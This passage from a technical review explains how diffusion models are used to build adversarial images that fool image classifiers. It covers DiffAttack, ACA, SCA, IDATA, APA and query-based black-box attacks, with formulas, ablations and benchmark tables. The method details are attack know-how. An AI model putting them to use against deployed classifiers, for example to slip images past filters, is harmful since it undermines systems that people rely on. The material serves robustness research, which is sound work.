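|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion | Deterministic | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random noise | Deterministic | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Random noise | Random, as in SDEdit | 0.50 | 0.43 |

In the frequency example, fine detail such as a wave at f = 30 has a typical strength of 0.33. At ᾱ = 0.5, random noising fades the wave to 0.24 and adds unrelated noise three times as strong, at 0.71. Inversion instead enlarges the wave to 0.75, so it looks like noise. Denoising then shrinks it back to its original strength, so an ideal inversion loses nothing at any depth.

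Real inversion loses some detail, mostly in its first steps. *There and Back Again* reports an insignificant change in reconstruction error when random noise replaces only the first 2 to 4 per cent of the steps, so the advantage of inversion should be clearer at greater depths.

Deterministic denoising also preserves edits to a partly noised image. After such an edit, the image usually no longer matches what the model would produce at that noise level. In *The Blessing of Randomness*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured this mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Assuming a perfect model, they proved that deterministic denoising leaves the divergence unchanged, while random denoising always reduces it.

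Adding 0.2 to every noisy number in the example shifts the noisy numbers by 0.32 of their standard deviation. After deterministic denoising, the results are still shifted by 0.32 of their own standard deviation, and the divergence is still 0.05. Random denoising reduces the shift to 0.22 and halves the divergence.

Nie and colleagues see this as an advantage of randomness, because an edit often introduces flaws that the model should repair. In their tests, random versions of several editing methods did better than the deterministic ones. An attacker, however, needs an alteration to survive denoising so that it can mislead the classifier. Deterministic denoising helps preserve the alteration, whereas purification adds random noise to an image to remove such alterations.

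## How is an inverted image turned into an adversarial example?

Because deterministic denoising preserves an alteration to a partly noised image, an attacker can search for one that barely changes the finished picture but makes a classifier err. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced such a method, DiffAttack, which they believe was the first adversarial attack to use a diffusion model. It inverts a photograph a quarter of the way to noise and alters the latent there. In the same month, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, described ACA (adversarial content attack), which inverts the photograph all the way. (The two groups are separate. Jianqi Chen is the first author of the DiffAttack paper and Zhaoyu Chen of the ACA paper.)

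### How DiffAttack searches for an alteration

DiffAttack uses Stable Diffusion and a surrogate classifier, and changes neither network. It adjusts only the partly noised latent:

1. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent, and DDIM inversion takes it through the first five of 20 noise levels.
2. The model denoises this latent in five steps, with the name of the photograph's true class as the prompt, and the decoder turns the result into a picture.
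3. The surrogate classifies the picture. The program computes how the classifier's error, along with two other measures, would change with each number in the noisy latent.
4. The program shifts the noisy latent slightly in the direction that helps the attack and goes back to step 2. It does this 30 times.

DiffAttack inverts the image without the prompt but denoises with a guidance strength of 2.5. It corrects this mismatch beforehand by adjusting the empty prompt, as null-text inversion does.

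The search looks for the noisy latent x_t that minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

α · L_attack + β · L_transfer + γ · L_structure

The first term, L_attack = −J(x′, y), makes the surrogate misclassify the denoised picture x′. Here y is the true label and J is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to y. If this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, J rises from 0.1 to 4.6. The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do.

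The second term is meant to mislead the diffusion model as well. In the model's cross-attention layers, the response to the word "pineapple" is strongest where the pineapple is, so the model has some ability to recognise objects. Jianqi Chen and colleagues average these responses over all the denoising steps and minimise their variance across the picture. Responses of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 at four positions have a variance of 0.0675, while four equal responses have a variance of 0. Spreading the response evenly weakens the link between the word and the object. The researchers hope that an alteration that misleads two very different networks will also mislead classifiers the attacker has never seen.

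The third term protects the layout. Self-attention layers compute how much each position in the picture should draw on every other position, and the resulting maps follow the outlines of objects. The program keeps an unaltered copy of the inverted latent, denoises it too, and compares the two sets of maps:

L_structure = ‖S − S_fixed‖²

The weights α, β and γ are 10, 10,000 and 100. They are a poor guide to the importance of each term, because the terms are on different scales.

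No term in this sum limits how much a single pixel can change. In one example from Jianqi Chen and colleagues, the largest change to a pixel was 0.84 of the full brightness range, compared with 0.063 for the attacks shown beside it, which do limit the change per pixel. Chen and colleagues still describe the altered picture as almost indistinguishable from the original.

Computing the gradient takes a lot of memory because the program has to work backwards through the decoder and all five denoising steps. In an expanded journal version of the paper, Jianqi Chen and colleagues measured 14 gigabytes and 30 seconds per image, compared with about 0.3 gigabytes and 0.2 seconds for a simple pixel attack.

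### Why five of 20 steps?

With Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the signal share is roughly 0.7 after five of 20 steps and 0.3 after ten. At the shallower depth, the latent still fixes most of the picture's broad structure. Jianqi Chen and colleagues tested the choice with an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes parts of a method to see what they contribute. They used Inception-v3, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, as the surrogate:

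| Inversion depth | Self-attention term | Adjusted empty prompt | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 steps | no | no | 97.9 | 0.372 |
| 5 of 20 steps | no | no | 66.7 | 0.142 |
| 5 of 20 steps | yes | no | 63.5 | 0.131 |
| 5 of 20 steps | yes | yes | 62.3 | 0.126 |

FID here compares the attacked pictures with a standard set of ImageNet photographs, and the unattacked originals score 57.8. FID falls by 36 points from the first row to the last, and halving the depth accounts for 31 of them. The two other safeguards improve it much less.

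A second test instead reached the halfway level with five inversion steps out of ten. This completely changed the structure of the images, and the results were so poor that the researchers did not report them.

If the inversion is too shallow, the latent determines the picture so firmly that the attack has little room to change it. Jianqi Chen and colleagues report that inverting four steps instead of five can lower the success rate while making the changes harder to notice. There is less evidence that too shallow an inversion weakens the attack, since the ablation above measures only image quality. Chen and colleagues also invert less than the usual quarter of the way for pictures that come out badly distorted.

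### The original results

Jianqi Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs with ImageNet labels. They used six surrogates in turn and tested each set of attacked pictures on ten other classifiers. Some were convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Others were transformers, which rely on self-attention, or Mixers, which use neither. The table shows the other classifiers' average accuracy on the attacked pictures, so lower means a stronger attack. Without an attack, average accuracy was 89.4 per cent. The competing attacks are pixel-limited and derived from the gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

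| Surrogate | Accuracy after DiffAttack | FID | Accuracy after best pixel attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 38.2 | 63.9 | 49.0 (S²I-FGSM) | 82.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 40.5 | 62.9 | 49.9 (MI-FGSM) | 76.4 |
| Swin-B | 38.8 | 65.5 | 40.6 (PI-FGSM) | 89.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 22.2 | 73.3 | 20.5 (S²I-FGSM) | 99.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 65.4 | 62.3 | 58.4 (PI-FGSM) | 92.5 |

With VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the other classifiers' correct answers by about 57 per cent. With Inception-v3, it did clearly worse than two older attacks, PI-FGSM and MI-FGSM, which left accuracies of 58.4 and 60.6 per cent. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and notes that DiffAttack's FID was much better. It does not discuss DiffAttack's narrower loss with ConvNeXt, but the journal version mentions it. With the sixth surrogate, ResNet-50, the journal version reports an accuracy of 39.2 per cent under DiffAttack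 and 40.9 per cent under the best of four pixel attacks.

DiffAttack was also weaker against the surrogate itself. The pixel attacks usually reduced the surrogate's accuracy to zero or nearly zero, whereas DiffAttack left Inception-v3 13.9 per cent accurate.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because the attacks damage the images by different amounts. For a fairer test, Jianqi Chen and colleagues removed DiffAttack's structure controls and compared it with combinations of pixel attacks, which were stronger but more visible than the individual attacks. DiffAttack's overall lead almost disappeared when the damage was similar. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the best combination left 26.2 per cent accuracy at an LPIPS of 0.295, and DiffAttack left 25.5 per cent at 0.279.

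### ACA: a search that starts from full noise

ACA first uses BLIP-2, a captioning program, to write a prompt for the photograph, then applies null-text inversion over all 50 steps. The inversion alone hardly misleads classifiers, which mislabelled 7.4 per cent of the rebuilt photographs on average, compared with 6.8 per cent of the originals.

The attack then adds an alteration δ to the recovered noise. It leaves the caption and the adjusted empty prompts alone, because they help preserve the meaning of the picture and the quality of the reconstruction. The search maximises

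J(x′, y) − 0.1 · (mean squared difference between the new picture and the original)

and allows no value of δ to exceed 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of random noise. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues assume that such a small shift keeps the content the same. Unlike DiffAttack, ACA has no term that protects the layout.

An exact gradient would have to pass back through 50 denoising steps, and the intermediate results would not fit in memory. ACA therefore uses a shortcut based on the formula for the clean-image estimate x̂_0, which divides by √ᾱ_T. If the noise estimate ε stayed fixed, a small increase in one value of the noise x_T would increase the corresponding value of x̂_0 by about 14.6 times as much (1/√ᾱ_T). ACA uses this constant in place of the whole chain of derivatives. But ε depends on x_T, so the constant can be far off. In the one-number example, where the images have a variance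 of 0.25, the true factor is about 0.5.

The size of the constant makes no difference, however, because ACA divides each gradient by its total size, adds it to the gradients from earlier rounds, and uses only the sign of the result to move each value. The shortcut therefore assumes that raising a value in the noise raises the value at the same place in the finished latent. In a real model, changing the noise at one place can affect many places in the picture, in either direction, and the shortcut does not account for this. The paper's ablations test two other parts of the method but do not compare the shortcut with an exact gradient. A recent attack, *IDATA* (2026), avoids the approximation by using reversible denoising steps, which keep memory use from growing with the number of steps.

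ACA's images fooled unseen classifiers far more often than those of eight competing attacks. With ViT-B, a transformer, as the surrogate, the other nine classifiers mislabelled an average of 58.7 per cent of ACA's images, compared with 36.2 per cent for the best competitor. Both figures include the roughly 7 per cent of photographs that classifiers mislabel even without an attack. The eight competitors were all unrestricted attacks that change colour, texture or shape, so the experiment does not compare ACA with pixel-limited attacks or DiffAttack. ACA took about two minutes per image, while the others took at most 20 seconds.

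The changes can be obvious. ACA altered the colour of the sky and the texture of a hot-air balloon in one example, and the shape and colour of a strawberry in another. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the subject sometimes changes, and suggest that the automatic captions may describe those photographs poorly.

Such cases can inflate the success rate, because the classifier's new answer may be correct. Jianqi Chen and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a colour-changing attack, NCF (Natural Color Fool), on photographs of birds. Colour distinguishes many of the species in that collection, so recolouring a bird can change its correct label.

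ACA's quality scores can't rule this out. They come from networks that rate how good a picture looks without comparing it with the original, so a picture can score well and still show something different. On NIMA, one of these networks, the attacked pictures scored 5.54 and the originals 5.15. Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues attribute such gains partly to the networks' training on photographs retouched by people, since ACA's changes resemble retouching.

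### Do changes in the latent transfer because they are semantic?

Both groups give similar reasons why their attacks work on unseen classifiers. A pixel attack tends to produce fine noise that exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. A change to the latent passes through the denoiser, which suppresses fine noise and leaves larger patterns that belong to the picture's content. Both groups argue that different classifiers rely on similar content, so the same change should mislead many of them.

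The frequency example from partial diffusion shows how a denoiser could favour broad changes. With a perfect model, deterministic denoising keeps each wave the same number of standard deviations from its mean. An alteration to the noisy image is therefore multiplied by the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one:

√P / √(ᾱ·P + 1 − ᾱ)

where P = 100/f² is the power of the clean image at frequency f.

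| Frequency | Starting at ᾱ = 0.7 | At ᾱ = 0.3 | At ᾱ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 2 | 1.19 | 1.75 | 4.72 |
| f = 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| f = 30 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

At about DiffAttack's depth, ᾱ = 0.7, a broad alteration comes out roughly twice as strong as a fine one of the same initial size, and near pure noise, where ACA works, 14 times as strong. This also helps explain how a small shift in the noise can visibly change a picture. The example is idealised, and Stable Diffusion works on latents, whose frequencies may not follow the same rule as those of pixels. The DiffAttack papers support this step mainly with images of the changes, which show large patterns.

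Whether broad changes transfer better is a separate matter. In the most direct test, Jianqi Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model and altered the pixels themselves, with a limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255 and the same number of rounds. They compared this with DiffAttack without its attention-spreading term. Inception-v3 was the surrogate, and the table groups the accuracies that remained on other classifiers:

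| Classifiers attacked | Altering pixels | Altering the latent |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, VGG-19, MobileNet-v2 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 88.3 | 77.9 |
| Four transformers | 86.6 | 74.2 |
| Two Mixers | 65.4 | 56.7 |
| Four classifiers trained to resist attacks | 68.0 | 46.9 |

The diffusion model helped overall, and the images also had lower FID and LPIPS. But it made almost no difference on the three older convolutional networks, which are the most similar to the surrogate. These networks may all be vulnerable to the same fine noise, so a pixel attack already transfers between them. The large gain on the last group fits this explanation, because those classifiers were trained on pixel attacks and resist them better than other kinds of change.

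Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues offer a second explanation for ACA's success on transformers. Stable Diffusion's noise predictor contains self-attention layers, so it partly resembles a transformer, and images that pass through it may fool transformers more easily. This could explain some of the gain in the third row of the table, but not the gains on ConvNeXt or the resistant classifiers, which are convolutional. Neither group tested the idea by using a diffusion model without self-attention.

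The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the semantic explanation. Removing the diffusion model also removed the prompt and the structure controls, so the gain can't be attributed to the denoiser alone. The pixel attack was also basic. With the same surrogate, PI-FGSM reduced average accuracy on the ordinary classifiers to 58.4 per cent, against 66.5 for this version of DiffAttack, although it damaged the pictures much more.

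The parts of DiffAttack designed specifically for transfer contribute little. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack left accuracy at 70.0 per cent without the prompt or the attention-spreading term, 66.5 with the prompt, and 65.4 with both. In another test, with VGG-19 as the surrogate, replacing the attention term with CLIP as an explicit second surrogate lowered accuracy slightly, from 38.2 to 37.3 per cent. Adding CLIP to the pixel attack S²I-FGSM helped far more, lowering accuracy from 49.0 to 41.4 per cent. Fooling a second network evidently helps whether or not the changes pass through a denoiser.

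Several other results suggest that a change needs to be more than semantic to transfer well. Altering the text prompt's embedding instead of the latent should produce the most meaningful changes, and these also pass through the denoiser. This version fooled the surrogate about as well as the standard one, reducing its accuracy to 13.4 per cent compared with 13.9, but it transferred less well, leaving other classifiers with 80.1 per cent accuracy compared with 65.4. Jianqi Chen and colleagues suggest that changing the text gives too little control over local areas of the picture.

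The comparison is not entirely fair to text changes, because the version that changed the text also pushed the surrogate towards a particular wrong label, its second choice. Adding a similar push to the standard attack raised accuracy on other classifiers from 65.4 to 70.4 per cent, so this push would explain only about a third of the gap.

Attacks that change colours also make broad, smooth changes, but they transferred worse than the best pixel attacks in most of the DiffAttack experiments. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, accuracy was 59.7 per cent under NCF, a colour attack, and 49.0 per cent under S²I-FGSM, a pixel attack. Changes to the latent don't always transfer better than changes to pixels either. With DeiT-B, a transformer, as the surrogate, accuracy was 31.2 per cent under DiffAttack, which changes the latent, and 25.7 per cent under S²I-FGSM.

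The researchers also confined the changes to the labelled object. This made the attack much weaker, leaving accuracy between 73.3 and 76.5 per cent. They attribute the weakening to classifiers' use of the background. But the restriction also halved LPIPS, so the attack may have weakened simply because it changed less of the picture.

The alterations seem to transfer to other classifiers mainly by obscuring the evidence for the correct label, not by adding convincing evidence for another. If they added recognisable features of another class, different classifiers should tend to agree on the new label. A targeted version of DiffAttack made its surrogate, VGG-19, choose the intended wrong label for 61.4 per cent of pictures, but other classifiers chose that label only 0.1 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among 1,000 labels. Larger changes raised this rate to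 3.7 per cent but badly distorted the pictures (LPIPS 0.508).

*IDATA* changes only the low frequencies of the latent and reports that this improves transfer. This result supports a narrower version of the explanation, based on the scale of the changes rather than their meaning.

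## Does better inversion make a stronger attack, and is inversion needed at all?

DiffAttack and ACA both rely on DDIM inversion, which loses some of the photograph before the attack changes anything. A more faithful inversion should make the attacked picture look more like the original. But it may not fool more classifiers, because a procedure that reliably restores a photograph may also undo the attacker's changes. Some later attacks rebuild the photograph more exactly, and others never recover its noise, so their results help separate the effect on resemblance from the effect on fooling classifiers.

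### Replaying stored noise

*SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces ACA's inversion with edit-friendly inversion, which stores a noise map for every step and reuses the maps to rebuild the photograph. LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that accepts images, writes a long description of the photograph to use as the prompt. The attack then searches for a change to the recovered noise that misleads a surrogate classifier, while keeping the noise maps fixed. As in ACA, no value in the recovered noise may change by more than 0.1.

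The fixed maps hold the picture in place, because each one adds the same correction even after the recovered noise has changed. The frequency example shows how strong this effect could be. With a perfect model and ordinary DDPM steps, replaying the noise maps multiplies a small alteration to a wave of power P = 100/f² by

√ᾱ · P / (ᾱ·P + 1 − ᾱ)

Starting near pure noise, at ᾱ = 0.005, this factor compares with DDIM's as follows:

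| Frequency | DDIM | Replayed noise maps |
|---|---|---|
| f = 2 | 4.72 | 1.58 |
| f = 10 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| f = 30 | 0.33 | 0.008 |

With replayed maps, a broad alteration comes out a third as strong as under DDIM, and a fine one almost vanishes. These factors are only a rough guide to SCA, which uses a faster solver and a real network, but one of SCA's tests fits them. When Pan and colleagues removed the prompt, a photograph of a coffee cup came back almost unchanged and the attack failed. The picture drifted from the original with a short caption and changed less with the long description. They show this comparison for only one photograph.

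SCA also needed a better gradient. ACA's shortcut treats the whole denoising process as multiplication by a constant. When SCA used this shortcut with ViT-B as the surrogate, its pictures fooled four other classifiers only about 23 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for unaltered photographs. Pan and colleagues instead shift the recovered noise in random directions, run the denoiser each time, and measure how the finished picture changes. They combine these measurements with the classifier's exact gradient for the finished picture, which raised the success rate to about 57 per cent.

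SCA is much faster than ACA, averaging 9.85 seconds per image compared with 125.33, mainly because it denoises in 10 to 20 steps. Its images are also closer to the originals, with an LPIPS of 0.136 compared with 0.597 for ACA. That gap is probably overstated, since two other groups measured ACA at 0.37 and 0.39, but SCA's images would still be much closer.

Its success on unseen classifiers hardly changed. The averages that Pan and colleagues print give SCA a lead of 3 to 4 percentage points, but they include the surrogate for SCA and exclude it for ACA. Excluding it from both gives these success rates:

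| Surrogate | ACA | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 59.3 |
| ViT-B | 58.7 | 58.7 |

SCA therefore stays closer to the original image, while its attacks transfer to other models about as well. We can't attribute all of the improvement in likeness to the inversion, because SCA also changed the captions, the solver and the gradient estimate.

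### Reversible steps as a way to save memory

Computing an exact gradient requires the network's intermediate results from every denoising step. *IDATA* avoids storing them all by using EDICT's reversible pair of latents. It keeps only the final pair and works backward from it. At each step, it recovers the previous pair, reruns the step to regenerate the network's intermediate results, computes the gradient, and discards those results. Memory use therefore stays constant at any inversion depth, but the method needs more computation.

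The attack inverts a photograph through 20 of 50 steps, then alters both latents of the pair over 20 rounds. The search rewards misclassification and penalises a high LPIPS. It changes only the low frequencies of the latents. A Haar wavelet transform splits each latent into the averages of 2 by 2 blocks and the differences within them, and the attack changes only the averages, so all four values in a block shift by the same amount.

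An ablation switched the two components on and off separately:

| Reversible steps | Low frequencies only | Average success (%) | LPIPS | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 67.1 | 0.162 | 37.9 |
| no | yes | 64.4 | 0.143 | 37.9 |
| yes | no | 67.3 | 0.159 | 13.1 |
| yes | yes | 65.0 | 0.138 | 13.1 |

Reversible steps cut memory use by about two thirds and left success practically unchanged. This is weak evidence about faithful inversion, though, because the attack uses reversibility only to retrace the denoising steps when computing the gradient. It inverts with a guidance setting of 0 and denoises with a setting of 1, so the photograph wouldn't come back exactly even without an attack.

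Ordinary DDIM could probably save most of the same memory with gradient checkpointing, a standard technique that stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest. A program could store the latent at each step and rerun the step when computing gradients. The latents for 20 steps take little more than a megabyte, whereas the network's intermediate results take up far more space. The ablation compares reversible steps only with storing the full chain, so it doesn't show how much memory they save over checkpointing.

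Restricting the attack to low frequencies made the pictures more like the originals but lowered success by 2 to 3 points. *IDATA* nevertheless says the restriction improves transfer. Low-frequency changes may transfer better than other equally visible changes, but the ablation doesn't compare them at equal visibility, so it gives little support to that idea.

The saved memory makes deeper inversion possible, but deeper inversion makes the changes more visible. The researchers tried several depths and allowed an LPIPS of at most 0.14. They chose 20 steps because attacks with shallower inversions transferred less well and 24 steps exceeded the limit, so visible change, rather than memory, limited the depth. Twenty steps is 40 per cent of the way to noise, compared with 25 per cent for DiffAttack. Under Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the signal share at 40 per cent is roughly 0.4.

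### Training the model on the photograph

Another way to protect the likeness is to leave the inversion as it is and adapt the model. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the conflict between keeping the picture the same and fooling the classifier. A search that pursues both aims can succeed more often simply by damaging the picture. When they penalized such a search for changing the picture, a stronger penalty improved the likeness but lowered the success rate.

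Their method, APA, handles the two aims in separate stages. The first stage runs ordinary diffusion training on the single photograph using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of trainable weights to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. Afterwards the model tends to produce that photograph even from altered noise.

The second stage inverts the photograph with DDIM and changes the recovered noise to mislead a surrogate. APA allows each value to shift by 0.4, four times ACA's limit. Two additions strengthen the search:

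- During the last ten denoising steps, the surrogate's gradient also adjusts the model's noise estimates, so the attack acts on the intermediate latents as well as on the recovered noise.
- The program mixes the finished picture with the clean-image estimates from those steps, randomly resizes, pads and brightens the mixtures, and averages the surrogate's gradients over them. This makes the attack less dependent on one classifier's peculiarities.

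Jiang and colleagues tested these additions with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, keeping the LoRA training throughout:

| Version | Success on surrogate (%) | Success on other classifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition, ACA's gradient shortcut | 96.8 | 48.3 |
| Adjusted noise estimates | 99.7 | 54.9 |
| Averaged gradients | 92.1 | 62.4 |
| Both additions | 99.6 | 75.3 |
| Both, with checkpointing instead of the shortcut | 99.7 | 88.0 |
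| As above, changing the prompt instead of the noise | 99.5 | 62.1 |

Without the additions, APA transferred less well than ACA despite allowing larger shifts. ACA reached 59.5 per cent with the same surrogate. The two attacks differ in other settings too, but this result suggests that anchoring the model to the photograph doesn't strengthen an attack by itself. Most of APA's strength comes from the way it computes and averages gradients. Some of the gain the table shows for checkpointing may come from using 10 inversion steps instead of 50.

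APA's first stage helps it achieve this strength while keeping the image closer to the original. The strongest version had an LPIPS of 0.23, compared with 0.37 for ACA. A version that changed the prompt's embedding instead of the noise had an LPIPS of 0.09 and still transferred slightly better than ACA. Prompt changes had transferred poorly in DiffAttack's experiments, so the rest of DiffAttack's method may have been partly responsible.

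### The same inversion with better information

All these attacks learn from a surrogate and rely on transfer. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps DiffAttack's inversion but drops the surrogate. The attack inverts the photograph through five of 20 steps, then sends trial pictures to the victim, the classifier under attack, and reads the probabilities the victim assigns to the labels. It needs these probabilities and full access to the diffusion model, but no access to the victim's inner workings.

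Yuhang Chen and colleagues adapted six ways of learning from such answers. The strongest without extra guidance, ZOsignSGD, estimates the gradient by trying small random changes to the latent x:

g = average over k of [S(x + η·u_k) − S(x)] / η · u_k

Here u_k is a random direction, η is the size of the trial change, and S is the log probability of the most likely wrong label. A direction that raises S a lot gets a large weight. The program then shifts every value of the latent by 0.05 in the direction given by the sign of g.

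It does this for the inverted latent and again after each of the five denoising steps, so it alters the latent at six noise levels. It makes two shifts per level with 60 queries, so a picture takes at most 360 queries. The table shows the average accuracy of eleven classifiers on the attacked pictures, along with LPIPS and the time per image for ResNet-50. "Shortcut" and "checkpointing" are APA's two ways of computing the gradient.

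| Attack | Starting point | Information from | Accuracy left (%) | LPIPS | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 89.4 | – | – |
| DiffAttack | Partly inverted photograph | Surrogate | 39.4 | 0.143 | 18.3 |
| ACA | Fully inverted photograph | Surrogate | 38.6 | 0.386 | 115.3 |
| NatADiff | Random noise | Surrogate | 34.3 | – | 90.3 |
| APA, shortcut | Inverted photograph | Surrogate | 28.0 | 0.250 | 87.3 |
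| APA, checkpointing | Inverted photograph | Surrogate | 17.7 | 0.220 | 82.9 |
| ZOsignSGD, 360 queries | Partly inverted photograph | Victim | 21.3 | 0.108 | 10.3 |
| ZOsignSGD, 720 queries | Partly inverted photograph | Victim | 12.1 | 0.107 | 12.2 |

DiffAttack and the query-based attack use the same kind of inversion to the same depth, but the query-based attack is far stronger and its pictures are closer to the originals. The main difference is that it learns from the victim model itself. It can do this only if the victim returns probabilities and accepts hundreds of similar pictures.

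The attack is much weaker when the victim returns only its chosen label. The researchers adapted Latent-HSJA, which needs only that label, to work on the same inverted latents. ResNet-50's accuracy was 37.9 per cent after 360 queries, compared with 20.8 per cent under ZOsignSGD, which uses the victim's probabilities. With more queries, Latent-HSJA's images were more like the originals but fooled the victim less often, because they lay so close to its decision boundary that saving them as ordinary 8-bit images often restored the correct label.

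Changing the latent at several noise levels mainly saves time. A second version of the attack used all its queries to change the inverted latent, and finished denoising before each query. With the same limit of 0.1 on the change, it was weaker, leaving ResNet-50 with 34.5 per cent accuracy. Raising the limit to 0.15 reduced accuracy to 20.9 per cent, about the same as changing every level within 0.1, and gave a slightly better FID. But the second version took 46.5 seconds per image, compared with 10.3 when changing every level.

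The query-based attack gives clearer evidence about depth than IDATA does. With 60 queries per level, average accuracy on ResNet-50 and ViT-B fell from 45.8 per cent after one inversion step to 18.3 after nine, but the deeper attack also used 600 queries instead of 120. Using more queries at each level helped more. Inverting five steps with 120 queries per level, 720 in total, left the two classifiers with about 12 per cent accuracy. Five steps with only 30 queries per level left 53.9 per cent, which is worse than a single step with 60, although it used more queries in total. So part of the apparent benefit of depth comes from the extra queries.

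A faithful prompt can hold an attack back, much as the stored noise maps do in SCA. Denoising with the name of the true class keeps pulling the latent towards ordinary pictures of that class. Yuhang Chen and colleagues weakened this pull by adding guidance towards the victim's most likely wrong label:

s · [ε(x, t, c_wrong) − ε(x, t)]

where c_wrong is a prompt naming the wrong label and s sets the strength. At s = 2.5 and 60 queries per level, average accuracy fell from 21.3 to 11.7 per cent, but LPIPS rose from 0.108 to 0.164. A second version searched for a small change to the original prompt's embedding. It left 15.4 per cent accuracy and raised LPIPS only to 0.111, but it took about 665 queries. Spending about the same number on the latent alone, without guidance, was more effective, as the 720-query row shows.

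### Attacks without inversion

NatADiff starts from random noise and uses a prompt that names both the true class and a chosen wrong class. The eleven classifiers had 34.3 per cent accuracy on its images, so the images transferred somewhat better than those of DiffAttack and ACA. An attack can therefore transfer well without recovering any photograph's noise.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, also generate pictures from fresh noise, but they use the gradient of the classifier they want to fool. The model generates a picture of a given class, such as "mushroom", and after each denoising step the program moves the image slightly towards a wrong label:

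x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + σ_t² · s · ∇ log p(y_wrong | x_{t−1})

Here σ_t is the amount of fresh noise at that step, s sets the strength of the attack, and p is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. After finishing a picture, the program also shifts the starting noise towards the wrong label and generates a new picture from it. It did this for five rounds in the experiments on ImageNet classes.

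This targeted attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8 per cent of attempts and took 9.2 seconds per picture. Its pictures transferred poorly, fooling ViT-B only 17.8 per cent of the time. A version that accepted any wrong label reached 36.0 per cent, compared with 17.4 for DiffAttack, which Dai and colleagues ran on pictures from the same generator. That version also produced lower-quality pictures, with an FID (lower is better) of 22.8, compared with 16.2 for the targeted attack and 12.3 for the generator's normal pictures.

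Attacks that start from fresh noise can also appear to succeed when the generative model has drawn the wrong class, and there is no original image to check the result against. Dai and colleagues found that this happened often with an older GAN-based attack. They report that it rarely happens with AdvDiff, although AdvDiff's images tend to combine features of both classes.

Diff-PGD, another attack from 2023, stays close to a given photograph without recovering its noise. Jiang and colleagues describe it as first changing the photograph's pixels within a fixed limit, using a surrogate classifier, and then redrawing the result with a diffusion model. They added momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier rounds, because their own method and ACA also use it. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this version fooled the other classifiers 57.5 per cent of the time on average, close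 to ACA's 59.5 per cent.

The results differ greatly between classifiers, which the averages don't show. Diff-PGD fooled ResNet-152, a close relative of the surrogate, 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.7 per cent for ACA. Against ViT-B, which has a very different design, Diff-PGD succeeded only 30.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.9 per cent for ACA. This fits the earlier finding that pixel changes transfer well between similar networks, while changes to the latent transfer better across different designs.

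### What inversion contributes

Recovering the noise matters most when the attacker needs a particular picture. An attacker who wants any mushroom that a classifier mislabels can generate one from random noise, but one who wants a particular photograph to pass a filter has to keep it recognisable. Inversion gives the model a starting point for redrawing that photograph. Researchers can also compare the result with the original to check whether its subject has changed. A comparison of this kind gives NatADiff an LPIPS of 0.738, but only because it compares each generated picture with a different photograph of the same class.

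Inversion does not guarantee a close likeness, however. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, ACA, which inverted each photograph all the way, strayed further from the originals (LPIPS 0.37) than Diff-PGD, which used no inversion (0.29). The attacks that stayed closest to their originals inverted only part of the way, replayed stored noise or trained the model on the photograph. Their success against unseen classifiers depended much more on the information available about the victim, the accuracy of the gradients and the size of the changes allowed than on inversion.

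## How well do these attacks work, and on which systems?

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because each team picks its own photographs and classifiers. *IDATA* tests nine attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven classifiers, using four of them in turn as the surrogate.

Two of the nine attacks, DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, change pixels within a fixed limit. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient, and PI-FGSM spreads its changes over patches. ReColorAdv and cAdv change colours, and the other five attacks use a diffusion model. For attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the table shows the average share of attacked pictures that the other ten classifiers mislabelled, and the LPIPS.

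| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Swin-B | Mixer-B | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 40.5 | 26.4 | 45.8 | 30.9 | 0.143 |
| PI-FGSM | 48.7 | 32.6 | 55.1 | 25.4 | 0.136 |
| ReColorAdv | 39.4 | 24.6 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.154 |
| cAdv | 40.9 | 20.8 | 46.0 | 27.3 | 0.156 |
| VENOM | 55.6 | 36.1 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 0.169 |
| ACA | 60.5 | 36.7 | 64.2 | 55.2 | 0.378 |
| DiffAttack | 60.9 | 34.6 | 61.2 | 53.1 | 0.137 |
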